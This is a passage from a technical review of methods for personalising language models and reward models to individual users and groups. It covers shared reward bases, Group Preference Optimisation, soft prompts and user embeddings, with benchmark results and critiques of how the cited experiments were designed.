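Full fine-tuning nearly memorised the training questions and scored about 30 points lower on new ones. LoRA trained far fewer parameters and memorised less, but did slightly worse on new questions. FaST beat both, so which directions a model can adjust seems to matter, as well as how many. Its lead was smaller with Llama-3.2-3B, where it beat full fine-tuning by 1.3 points on DnD and only matched LoRA on ELIP.

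A developer can therefore get some of the benefit without any other user's choices, and the user's answers can stay on their device. However, the test may overstate how well FaST works. GPT-4o proposed the features, wrote the responses and made the simulated users' choices. The eight ELIP users are all the combinations of three two-way preferences (expertise, detail and tone), which a list of 20 features can easily cover. Real people may differ in ways that GPT-4o does not list.

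### Bases learned from other users' choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the basis from choices instead. It takes 4,096 features from an existing, frozen reward model and trains one matrix that turns them into a few basis rewards. Each user's weights are non-negative and add up to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. The accuracies below are for new users, and the baseline is a single reward model trained on the same features for everybody.

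| Data | Contributors, with comparisons from each | Comparisons from each new user | Single model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000, with 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 1,000, with 45 | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR | 20, with 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TL;DR | 20, with 150 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643, with about 4 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

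The PersonalLLM results are close to a best case. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulated each user by assigning random weights to ten existing reward models. Every user's reward is therefore a weighted sum of the same ten functions, which is the structure LoRe assumes. When the users are alike, a single model does well and personalisation adds less, as the one-trait formula would suggest.

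TL;DR and PRISM contain real people's choices. On TL;DR, LoRe's lead shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each contributor supplies 150 comparisons instead of 100, mainly because the single-model baseline improves, so some of the earlier lead may have come from a poorly trained baseline. The PRISM result is more surprising, because about four comparisons per person add ten points. If every user had the same weights, LoRe would reduce to a single linear score like the baseline, so the gain must come from the personal weights or from differences in training.

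*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) points to a weakness in this method. LoRe learns ψ from everybody but fits each user's weights from that user's comparisons alone. With k weights and four comparisons, this has the same problem as the "user's ratings alone" column of the first table, on a smaller scale. The paper's alternative, VRF, pools data at this stage too. It turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's taste and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. It then averages the estimates, weighting each by one over its variance, the same rule that gave the best weight in the one-trait example. Training also pulls each user's estimate towards patterns common among the contributors. In the paper's tests on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM, VRF beat all the methods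 it was compared with.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which has a simpler safeguard of penalising large personal weights. This is equivalent to assuming that users' weights vary around zero with a known variance. The weights stay small when a user has given few answers and grow as evidence accumulates. However, the penalty pulls a new user towards having no preference rather than towards the average preference.

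After each answer, PReF also selects the next pair of responses for the user to compare, choosing the pair where the user's preference is most uncertain given the answers so far. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In terms of the earlier formula, better questions make each answer more informative, so the user has to answer fewer of them.

With simulated users, PReF's responses beat those of the unpersonalised model 77% of the time after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 30 comparisons. PReF learned from the first 15, and in the last 15 the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The basis, which came entirely from simulated users, therefore carried over to real people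 to some extent. But the volunteers never compared their own personalised responses with responses tuned for someone else, so some of the 67% could reflect changes that most people would like.

Training PReF requires several people to judge the same pairs of responses, which most datasets do not provide. Participants in PRISM each held their own conversations, so their judgements do not overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had to add judgements from users simulated by a language model.

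How training divides the basis into separate scores also matters. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 20 basis rewards and prompt-dependent weights on about 700,000 ordinary comparisons. In the usual version, the basis rewards came out nearly alike. A second version added penalties that made them differ from one another and made each prompt rely on only a few. Wang and colleagues then adapted the weights to single criteria, such as humour or scientific rigour, using 50 examples of each. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points in the second version and 9.6 in the usual one. Adapting to PersonalLLM's simulated users changed accuracy much less, with the second version gaining 2.5 points and the usual one losing 0.7. A criterion such as humour can be further from average taste than most individual users are, which leaves more room for improvement.

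### Borrowing from similar users

A system can also draw directly on stored feedback from past users. It finds those whose choices are most like the new user's and uses what they preferred on similar requests. Zollo and colleagues built PersonalLLM partly to test this kind of learning. It has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and developers can simulate as many past users as they want. They argue for learning across users because a language model has far too many possible responses to try out on one person.

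In the one-trait model, looking up similar users replaces the population mean with the mean of a narrower group, in which t² is smaller. If t² fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the group mean would carry as much information as 50 ratings, compared with ten for the population mean, and the error for a user with five ratings would fall from 0.067 to 0.018. This assumes that the system can identify the right group from only those five ratings.

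Inconsistent choices make it difficult to identify users with similar tastes. Suppose two people have identical tastes, and each picks their preferred response 73% of the time. They will agree on about 61% of comparisons, while two people with unrelated tastes agree on 50%. The first pair would need nearly 90 shared comparisons for their expected agreement to be two standard deviations above chance. If each picks the preferred response 90% of the time, about ten are enough. A system that relies on similar users should therefore ask new users about pairs of responses on which people hold firm and opposing views, and average over many similar users instead of relying on the closest match.

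CoPL, a collaborative preference learning method that Choi, Cho and colleagues published in 2025, also uses signals from multiple users. Lee and colleagues distinguish it from LoRe and PReF because it does not split the reward into shared scores and personal weights.

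## Group Preference Optimisation

LoRe and PReF adapt to a new user by fitting a few weights to that user's choices. Group Preference Optimisation (GPO) adapts without this fitting step. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a small separate network that takes some of a group's known preferences as input and predicts the others. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many users or groups to learn how to adapt to a new one from a few examples.

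A "group" can be a demographic category such as women or Republicans, a country, or a single person. For a category or a country, a preference is a share, such as the 40% of members who chose an answer. For one person, it is a choice or a rating. Xie and colleagues see groups as a way to deal with sparse feedback, because people with similar preferences can pool their data. A person treated as a group of one must supply every example alone, but the network can still use what it learned from other people.

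### How the predictor learns

GPO needs a dataset of examples from each training group. Each example has a vector x, which represents a prompt and one response, and a number y, which measures how much the group likes that response. To get x, the developer runs the joined text through the base language model and averages the model's token vectors. A prompt and response totalling 500 tokens become a single vector, so dozens of examples fit into the input of a small network.

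That network, the predictor, is a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer, each item in the input can draw information from other items, a mechanism called attention. The base model stays frozen while the predictor repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a training group at random.
2. Pick a number m at random, and split the group's n examples at random into m context examples and n − m targets.
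3. Take in the context examples with their scores and the targets without theirs.
4. Predict the missing scores, and adjust the predictor's weights to make the true scores more probable.

With θ for the predictor's weights and g for the group, training maximises

L(θ) = E_{g,m} [ Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p_θ(y_i | x₁, y₁, …, x_m, y_m, x_i) ]

Each term in the sum is the log probability the predictor assigns to a target's true score, given the context and the target's vector. E is the average over random groups and context sizes.

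Because the group keeps changing, the predictor has to infer the current group's preferences from the context instead of learning those of a single group. Varying m, from 10 to 100 in the experiments, trains it to do this with both little and plenty of evidence. The predictor thus learns a form of partial pooling.

Zhao and colleagues made two changes to the standard transformer. First, they removed the positional encodings, numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Language models use these because word order affects meaning, but a group's survey answers have no meaningful order, and with the encodings the same answers in a different order could lead to different predictions. Second, they combined each x and its y into one item, with a 0 in place of y for the targets. If x and y were separate items, the predictor could not match scores to responses without positional encodings.

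The other change restricts attention so that context examples can attend to one another, but a target can attend only to the context. Targets have no known scores, so attending to other targets would add no evidence about the group's preferences. It would also make the prediction for one question depend on which other questions the developer happened to ask at the same time.

Zhao and colleagues tested both changes together by comparing GPO with an ordinary transformer, which kept the positional encodings and predicted the targets one after another, so an early mistake could affect later predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the ordinary transformer scored between 0.77 and 0.78, depending on how many groups were available for training. GPO scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

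### One survey question from start to finish

One question in the US data asks people whether they are "very", "somewhat", "not too" or "not at all" satisfied with the way democracy is working in their country. Suppose the true shares in a new group are 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and a developer wants to predict them from the group's answers to 15 other questions.

The base model produces four vectors, each from the question joined to one of its answers. With Alpaca-7B, one of the two base models in the experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers. If the 15 other questions also have four options each, the context has 60 items, each with a vector and the share of the group that chose that answer. The four target items have a 0 in place of the share. All the options of a question must be together in either the context or the target. Otherwise, the predictor could calculate a missing share by subtracting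 the others from 100%.

The predictor processes the 64 items in one pass and outputs a raw score for each target, say 0.2, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives shares of 15%, 40%, 29% and 16%. If this were a training group, the developer would adjust the predictor's weights to bring these shares closer to the true ones. For a new group, the weights stay the same, and adapting to another group only means replacing the 60 context items.

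To grade a prediction on ordered answers like these, Zhao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the distribution would have to move and how far. For adjacent options one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between the predicted and true running totals, starting from the first option. The predicted totals here are 15%, 55% and 84%, and the true ones are 10%, 50% and 80%, so the gaps of 5, 5 and 4 points add up to a distance of 0.14. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is 3 for four options, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.953. A guess of 25% for every option would score 0.933, so small differences on this scale can be important.

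### From predictions to responses

GPO's predictor does not generate text. Its predicted shares may be all a developer wants for a survey, but a chatbot developer must still use them to choose or change the language model's responses. Zhao and colleagues explain how in an appendix, although their experiments cover only survey questions.

One option is reranking, in which the language model writes several responses, the predictor scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If the training data consists of preference pairs, the predictor instead estimates which of two responses the group would prefer. The developer then compares every pair of responses, which takes 45 comparisons for ten responses, and picks the one that wins most often. The comparisons take little compute because the predictor is small, but writing ten responses to every request takes much more.

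The alternative is to use the predictor as a reward model and fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning. This avoids generating the extra responses but loses GPO's main convenience, because the language model must be fine-tuned again for each new group.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki trained GPO's predictor by federated learning in *PluralLLM* (2025). They later used such predictors as reward models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). A predictor for each country rated the answers of one small language model, Gemma-2B-it, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single reward. They wanted one model that was fair to all the countries, so the experiment does not test whether GPO can personalise a language model. They graded the model by how closely its answers matched the predictors' outputs, so errors in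 the predictors would not show up in the results.

GPO is easy to confuse with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. In GRPO, the "group" is a set of responses that one model writes to the same prompt. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, and it doesn't require a group of people. A developer could combine the two methods by using GPO's predictions as the rewards in GRPO. *GroupDPO* (2026) also uses "group" for several responses to one prompt. Group robust policy optimisation, which Srewa and colleagues discuss as related work, is also abbreviated to GRPO, but it does concern groups of people.

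### Results for demographic groups and countries

Zhao and colleagues used survey data from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The data they used from OpinionQA covered 500 contentious questions and 22 US groups, defined by region, education, gender, ideology, income, party, race or religion. The data from GlobalOpinionQA covered 2,554 questions and 14 countries, including Nigeria, Japan, Brazil and Germany. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. Each new group supplied 15 context examples with Alpaca-7B as the base model and 20 with Llama2-13B-chat.

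GPO had the highest average alignment score on both datasets, 7.1% higher than the next best method's on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA.

Prompting worked poorly. Telling the language model which group to represent helped somewhat, but giving it the group's 15 or 20 example answers made its predictions worse than giving it no information. Zhao and colleagues suspect that lists of questions with percentages differed too much from the models' training text.

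Training a separate model for each group on the same few examples also worked poorly. Fine-tuning the language model with LoRA worked better than prompting, but a reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning, possibly because of overfitting, according to the paper. Both methods had only 15 or 20 examples to train on, the same problem a private adapter has.

The closest alternative to GPO was in-context fine-tuning, which also learns from other groups. The developer writes a group's answers to several questions into a prompt, adds a new question, and fine-tunes the language model itself to answer as a member of that group. After training on many groups, the model can adapt to a new one from the prompt alone. This method ranked second on OpinionQA, and on GlobalOpinionQA it ranked second with Llama2 and third with Alpaca. It took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO, and prompt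 length limits how many examples it can use. Its training signal is also noisier, because it learns from single answers drawn at random in proportion to the share of the group that chose each one, whereas GPO learns from the shares themselves.

A language model should have one advantage over GPO's small predictor, namely knowledge of the world. When Zhao and colleagues added a description of each group to GPO's input, its score on OpinionQA fell by 0.01 to 0.02. They suggest that the predictor cannot interpret a description of an unfamiliar group. It was trained on at most 18 groups, so it had little chance to learn what a word like "Hindu" implies about someone's opinions.

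The experiments leave some doubt about how much GPO adapts to each group. Zhao and colleagues split the data by group but do not describe splitting it by question, so the predictor's training data probably included the training groups' answers to the test questions. Predicting the training groups' average answer to each question might therefore score well too, but the paper does not compare GPO with this simple method. The US groups also overlap (a woman from the South who votes Democrat counts in three of them), so some of the people in a test group will also have contributed to training groups.

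Some evidence suggests that GPO does more than reproduce the average. On a question about climate change, its predictions for six groups differed in roughly the same ways as the real answers. For Nigeria, fewer than ten context examples improved GPO's score, which could not happen if it ignored the context. However, without a comparison with the average, it is unclear how much of the total gain comes from adaptation.

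### Results for individuals

In a test closer to personalisation, Zhao and colleagues took 100 people from each of OpinionQA's 15 surveys, with 30 answers from each person. Twelve of the answers (40%) served as context and the other 18 as targets. GPO trained on 40% of the people and made predictions for the rest. Each person chose only one option per question, so they measured how often GPO gave that option the highest score.

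GPO was consistently more accurate across the 15 topics than in-context fine-tuning and than prompts describing the person's age, income, religion and other characteristics. It was also more accurate than separate fine-tuned models and reward models for each person, but the researchers made this comparison only on the survey about guns, because training so many models would have taken too much computation.

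Twelve answers is encouragingly few, but the surveys were a favourable setting. All 30 questions in a survey concern the same topic, so 12 answers about guns reveal a lot about the other 18. Everybody also answers the same questions, whereas chatbot users write their own prompts on many subjects, so the predictor would rarely have seen how other people judged the same responses.

### Stated limits

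Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that surveys may not represent a whole group, and that all their data was in English, even the answers from countries where most people speak another language. They tested only multiple-choice questions and left long responses to future work. They also warn that a predictor trained on a group's preferences will reproduce any prejudices those preferences contain, which could make a language model less helpful or more harmful. If a model matches a group's views well, someone could misuse it to persuade the group's members.

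Another limitation is that both base models are from 2023. Newer language models are much better at using examples in a prompt, so the poor results for prompting may no longer hold.

### Later tests on surveys and conversations

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts a country's survey answers without using any real answers from that country or others. A language model writes several plausible viewpoints for each demographic group and predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer, and the method averages these predictions. On GlobalOpinionQA, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between its predictions and the real answers was 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the language model. This measure ignores the order of the options, and 0 means a perfect match. GPO's scores of 0.80 to 0.82 in the comparison with an ordinary transformer correspond to distances of 0.18 to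 0.20. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues covered 131 countries rather than 14 and did not test GPO, but it suggests that a few real answers from a group are still valuable.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses survey answers for training and reports accurate predictions even for groups absent from the training data.

GPO has done less well at predicting people's judgements of chatbot responses. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) adapted it to preference pairs from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two unnamed models. They kept only the pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better response, which made the test difficult. The median user had 7 pairs in Chatbot Arena and 22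 in PRISM. With base models of three sizes, GPO predicted 54–58% of choices correctly on Chatbot Arena and 55–56% on PRISM (guessing would give 50%). A LoRA reward model with no personalisation reached 68–71% on Chatbot Arena and 62–64% on PRISM.

The comparison is unfair to GPO because the non-personalised model was trained on the unfiltered data. For Chatbot Arena, the unfiltered data had about 23,000 training examples, while GPO's filtered data had only 23 training users. Still, the comparison shows that a developer may gain more from a lot of data about people in general than from a method that adapts to each person.

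*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for GPO on the same benchmark, at 58–59% on Chatbot Arena and 57–59% on PRISM. The paper's own reward model, which writes a description of the user's preferences and a list of criteria before scoring the responses, reached 73% and 65–66%. OpenAI's o3 reached 69% and 64% without any fine-tuning when prompted to reason the same way. Prompting a strong language model therefore worked better than GPO on this task, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues (2023) found on surveys.

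*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison, which gave each method in the table below the same labelled comparisons and the same 4,096 features for each response. The table shows their accuracy for new users. Like LoRe, MRM and PerSPL give each user a weighted combination of shared basis rewards. MRM also learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new user in a few training steps. PerSPL also estimates which responses each user would like from a pool that nobody has judged, then trains on that pool.

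| Data | Non-personalised reward model | GPO | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 89.0% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 63.2% | 66.4% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per contributor | 64.3% | 64.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per contributor | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
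| Chatbot Arena | 78.1% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

GPO did about as well as the non-personalised model in four of the five rows. It had a clear lead only on HelpSteer2, where Skywork V2, an existing reward model, scored slightly higher than GPO without further training (67.4%). LoRe beat GPO in every row, though only slightly on Chatbot Arena. GPO's accuracy also varied more across training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points over five runs on PersonalLLM, compared with 0.9 for LoRe.

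GPO did better when Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. It adapted well to new simulated users with 30 to 300 comparisons each, but failed on a dataset of users with sharply opposed preferences.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), who developed MRM, argue that methods with the same fixed model weights for everybody depend entirely on the quality of the context, and that a few examples are not enough to tell users apart. But MRM has to learn about a new user from the same few examples. It only has to estimate a short list of weights on basis rewards, whereas GPO's predictor has to learn how to turn examples into predictions, which probably takes more training users. That would explain why LoRe and MRM did better with equal data.

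The kind of feedback may matter as well. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically that a transformer cannot in general adapt correctly to new people from examples in its input if those examples contain only binary choices. It can if they also include response times, which indicate how strong each preference is. Unlike a single preference pair, GPO's survey data contains similar information, because it gives the share of a group that chose each answer, such as 90% or 55%.

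GPO's predictor is closely related to neural processes, a family of networks that learn to predict from small sets of examples. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach by using neural processes to adapt the language model itself as well as the reward, which would remove the need for a separate reranking step.

GPO is now mainly a standard baseline for newer methods. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests it with and without a description of the user, and *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses it to pick the best of 64 generated texts. GPO is still a reasonable choice for predicting how a new group will answer questions that many other groups have already answered. The shared-basis methods have so far made better use of the same data for learning one person's taste in chatbot responses.

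## Soft prompts and user embeddings

GPO predicts which responses a group would like but does not change how the language model writes. A soft prompt does change the model's writing, and it has far fewer trainable parameters than a LoRA adapter.

### How a soft prompt works

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. An ordinary prompt can supply only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary. A soft prompt consists of k extra vectors that can take any values, so they usually match no word. The developer places them before the embeddings of the request, and the input becomes

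[p₁, …, p_k, x₁, …, x_n]

where the p's are the soft prompt and the x's are the n tokens of the request. Training freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the p's. The model then draws information from these vectors through attention, as it does from ordinary words.

A soft prompt of k vectors, each with d dimensions, has k × d trainable numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, eight vectors contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. The rank-8 LoRA adapter described earlier has 4.19 million, or 128 times as many. At two bytes per number, soft prompts for a million users would take about 66 GB, compared with 8.4 TB for the adapters.

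A soft prompt can also do less than LoRA, because it influences the model only through attention, whereas LoRA changes weights that process every token. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa et al., 2026) tested both on PersonaMem, a benchmark of long user histories. The paper's method stores a small matrix for each user, which a shared network turns into a soft prompt that depends on the request. It beat LoRA by up to 8.8% and ordinary soft prompts by up to 54.4%. These maximum gains may come from different base models, but they suggest that ordinary soft prompts did much worse than LoRA.

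### Trained vectors and encoded vectors

A developer can obtain a user's vectors in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both give the language model the same kind of input.

One way is to train a separate soft prompt on each user's data alone. A prompt of eight vectors trained on sixteen tweets has about 110 parameters for every token of training text. That is far fewer than LoRA's 14,000, but the parameters still greatly outnumber the tokens, so the prompt may still overfit.

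The other way is to train an encoder, a network that takes a user's history as input and outputs the vectors. The encoder may have tens of millions of weights, but it learns them from many users' data. A new user's vectors come from one pass through the encoder, with no training on that user. If people who like three particular war films usually like historical dramas too, the encoder can learn this from the training data and apply it to someone who has rated only those three films.

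A "user embedding" is a vector that summarises one user and conditions a shared model, and the term covers both cases. To tell whether a method helps people with short histories, one has to check how it produces the embedding for someone who was not in the training data.

### Encoding film histories

*User Embedding Model for Personalized Language Prompting* (Doddapaneni, Sayana and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, describes an early encoder for soft prompts, the User Embedding Module (UEM). The task, on MovieLens data, is to name the genres a user likes and dislikes, given films the user has rated. A frozen text model first produces three vectors for each film, one for its title and genre, one for the user's rating and one for its description. The encoder, a three-layer transformer with 65 million weights, combines these into one soft-prompt vector per film. Another 20 learned vectors,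 the same for every user, describe the task. Training updated the weights of both the encoder and the language model, FlanT5. It used data from 117,000 users, and another 5,000 were kept for testing.

*PERSOMA* (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with a stronger language model, the smallest version of PaLM 2, and tested whether that model could stay frozen. It split users in almost the same way, with 114,000 for training and 5,000 new ones for testing. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted genres that are correct with the share of correct genres that the model predicts. A score of 1 is perfect. The PERSOMA rows use its best-performing encoder, a simple network that processes each film separately.

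| Method | 5 films | 10 films | 50 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the user's most and least watched genres | 0.177 | 0.181 | 0.168 |
| UEM with FlanT5 Base | 0.252 | – | 0.396 |
| FlanT5 Base, fine-tuned, history as text | 0.273 | – | – |
| LongT5 Base, fine-tuned, history as text | – | – | 0.529 |
| PERSOMA, frozen language model | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.541 |
| PERSOMA, language model also trained | 0.278 | 0.316 | 0.569 |
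| PaLM 2, fine-tuned, history as text | 0.285 | 0.335 | Too long |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, not fine-tuned, history as text | 0.187 | 0.221 | 0.261 |

With histories of five or ten films, plain text worked slightly better than PERSOMA's encoded vectors. Hebert and colleagues also tried five ways of choosing which films to include, and text did better with each of them at both lengths. PERSOMA did better only when they left out the film descriptions. They acknowledge that text may be preferable for short histories.

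The main benefit of these encoders is that they reduce the computation needed to use long histories. Fifty films take about 16,000 tokens as text but only 130 input positions with PERSOMA. LongT5, which can process long texts, scored much higher than UEM on histories of 50 films, but training it took four times as long on four times as many processors. Das and colleagues report that their soft prompts outperformed text when the history was 128,000 tokens long.

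In the UEM paper's main results, encoded histories of 100 films score 0.404 and 0.444 with two sizes of FlanT5. These scores are 0.13 and 0.18 higher than those for text prompts, which included only five films. The paper reports larger gains over text prompts, of up to 0.21 and 0.25, but in the main results these are the gaps between the encoded histories and the counting rule (0.192).

Compressing a history too far also loses information. When PERSOMA used an encoder that always outputs 20 vectors, the score for 50 films with a frozen language model fell from 0.541 to 0.339. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) addresses this kind of loss with an extra network that repairs the encoder's summary of a user before turning it into a soft prompt.

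### P-RLHF

Film ratings are plentiful, but a chatbot developer is more likely to have preference pairs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), which learns user embeddings from such pairs and uses them as soft prompts. It has three kinds of embedding:

- The explicit embedding comes from what users write about themselves, such as their age or what they want from a chatbot. It consists of the ordinary token embeddings of that text, so it works like a written profile in the prompt.
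- The implicit embedding comes from a user's choices. For user i it is e_i = e₀ + o_i, where e₀ is common to everybody and o_i is the user's own offset.
- The generic embedding is e₀ alone, which the model uses for anyone who was not in the training data.

With ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, each user has an offset of 40,960 numbers. A more compact version learns K shared embeddings and represents each user as a weighted combination of them, so each user needs only K numbers. This resembles LoRe's weighted average of basis rewards.

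Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Suppose a user preferred response y₁ to y₂. With π for the probability under the model being trained and π₀ for the probability under the original model, define

m_i = β [ log(π(y₁ | x, e_i) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x, e_i) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ]

This margin is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the other, and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. P-RLHF minimises

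−α log σ(m_i) − (1 − α) log σ(m₀)

averaged over all pairs, where m₀ is the same margin with the generic embedding in place of e_i. The first term fits each user's embedding. The second fits e₀ to everybody's choices, and α balances the two. Li and colleagues also trained a shared LoRA adapter on the language model, so P-RLHF changes more than the soft prompt.

The formula for e_i adds an offset o_i to a common part, as partial pooling does, but it has no term that pulls o_i towards zero when a user has supplied little data. The offset for a user with three comparisons can therefore overfit them.

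The clearest test used the TL;DR summaries. Li and colleagues replaced the workers' real choices with simulated ones, making 70% of workers always prefer the longer summary and 30% the shorter. They trained on the ten workers with the most comparisons, then repeated the experiment with 40.

| Method | 10 workers: in training | 10 workers: new | 40 workers: in training | 40 workers: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
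| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| P-RLHF, individual offsets | 91.0% | 55.3% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| P-RLHF, five shared embeddings | 91.1% | 54.6% | 91.7% | 56.8% |

For the ten workers in the training data, accuracy rose by more than 30 points. It rose most for the three who preferred short summaries, from 25% to 94%. Accuracy did not rise for new workers, because they all receive the same generic embedding. A single comparison would reveal whether a simulated worker prefers long or short summaries, but P-RLHF cannot use it without further training. The ten workers supplied about 2,330 comparisons each, so the experiment also doesn't show that the method works with short histories.

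In a second experiment, six simulated users each supplied between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons. GPT-4 preferred P-RLHF's responses to ordinary DPO's 91% of the time, and to those of a model given the user's preference in its prompt 70% of the time. All six users were in the training data.

The third experiment used real feedback from PRISM. GPT-4o judged 76 pairs of responses for ten users from the training data and ten new ones. P-RLHF won 62–66% of the comparisons against ordinary DPO, although both methods had the users' written profiles. The paper combines the results for the two groups and gives no separate figure for new users. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A tie counts as a win for both sides, so if 20% of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each have a win rate of 60%. Li and colleagues also describe a reward-model version of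 P-RLHF, which Dong and colleagues included in their comparison of personalisation methods.

### Compact user representations in 2026

*Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ways of obtaining vectors in one method, TAP-PER. Each user has eight trained vectors of their own, and a shared encoder produces eight more from the user's history, giving more weight to items that are recent or relevant to the current request. TAP-PER adds the two sets together and places the result before the request. A shared LoRA adapter, trained at the same time, helps the frozen model respond to the soft prompt.

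The shared parts have about 205 million weights, so the method is compact only when there are many users. For 1,000 users, the total is 5.7% of what OPPU's private adapters would need.

Cao and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on each task with other people's data, then tested on the most active LaMP users, as OPPU did. In a separate experiment, they trained the personal stage on half of these users and tested on the other half. The new users had no trained vectors, so their soft prompts came entirely from the encoder.

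| Users and method | Movie tagging, accuracy | Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training: task model only | 59.5% | 0.512 |
| In training: with encoder | 65.7% | 0.507 |
| In training: with encoder and own vectors | 75.1% | 0.538 |
| New: task model only | 60.7% | 0.528 |
| New: with encoder | 62.7% | 0.575 |

In movie tagging, new users gained two points, compared with nearly 16 for users in the training data. More than half of the larger gain came from the vectors trained on each user's own films. Accuracy for new users stayed between 62.6% and 62.9% however much of their history the encoder received. If the two-point gain came from information about the individual, more history should have increased it, so much of that gain may come from the extra training of the shared parts. Titles improved with more history, but that test had only 107 examples across all users, so the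 results in the table may be noisy.

Cao and colleagues found that updating a user's own vectors from one or two examples could be unstable. They recommend relying on the encoder at first and training those vectors once there is enough data.

A user representation can be smaller still if it adjusts a shared adapter instead of forming a soft prompt. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, placed a short user code z between the two matrices of a shared LoRA:

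W_u = W₀ + B diag(z_u) A

Here diag(z_u) is a matrix with the code on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each number in the code strengthens, weakens or reverses one of the shared adapter's r directions, so a user needs only r numbers. An encoder computes the code from one to eight past interactions. During training, the encoder receives some of a user's interactions, and the adapted model predicts the others. Another 2026 method, LINEUP, describes a user with eight numbers.

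On HiCUPID, a benchmark for personal assistants, this method reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.416 with a single interaction from each user, compared with 0.389 for a LoRA fine-tuned on that interaction and 0.161 for the unadapted model. The score was still 0.416 with eight interactions, so most of the gain over the unadapted model probably comes from learning what kind of answer the benchmark expects. A separate score for how well the content suited the user rose from 5.95 to 6.24, but LoRA did equally well with eight interactions, at 6.26. Chen and colleagues also built a soft-prompt version and report that it gives consistent improvements.

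A fixed summary of a user can also become outdated as their tastes change. *LATTE* (2026) tracks how a user's texts have differed from those of similar people over time, forecasts the user's current position, and passes that forecast to a frozen model as a single soft-prompt vector.

### When the encoder ignores the user

An encoder can output nearly the same vectors for everyone, so the system has a user embedding but no personalisation. Kim and Kim found this problem in variational preference learning (VPL), a method from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). VPL's encoder turns a user's preference pairs into a normal distribution, with a mean and variance for each number in a user code. The reward model scores responses using a code drawn from this distribution. To prevent overfitting, training penalises distributions that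 differ from a standard normal one, with mean 0 and variance 1.

The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the standard normal distribution for every user. The reward model can still predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone, because people often agree. If the feedback is noisy, information about individual users may improve the predictions too little to offset the penalty. The encoder then stops distinguishing between users, a failure known as posterior collapse.

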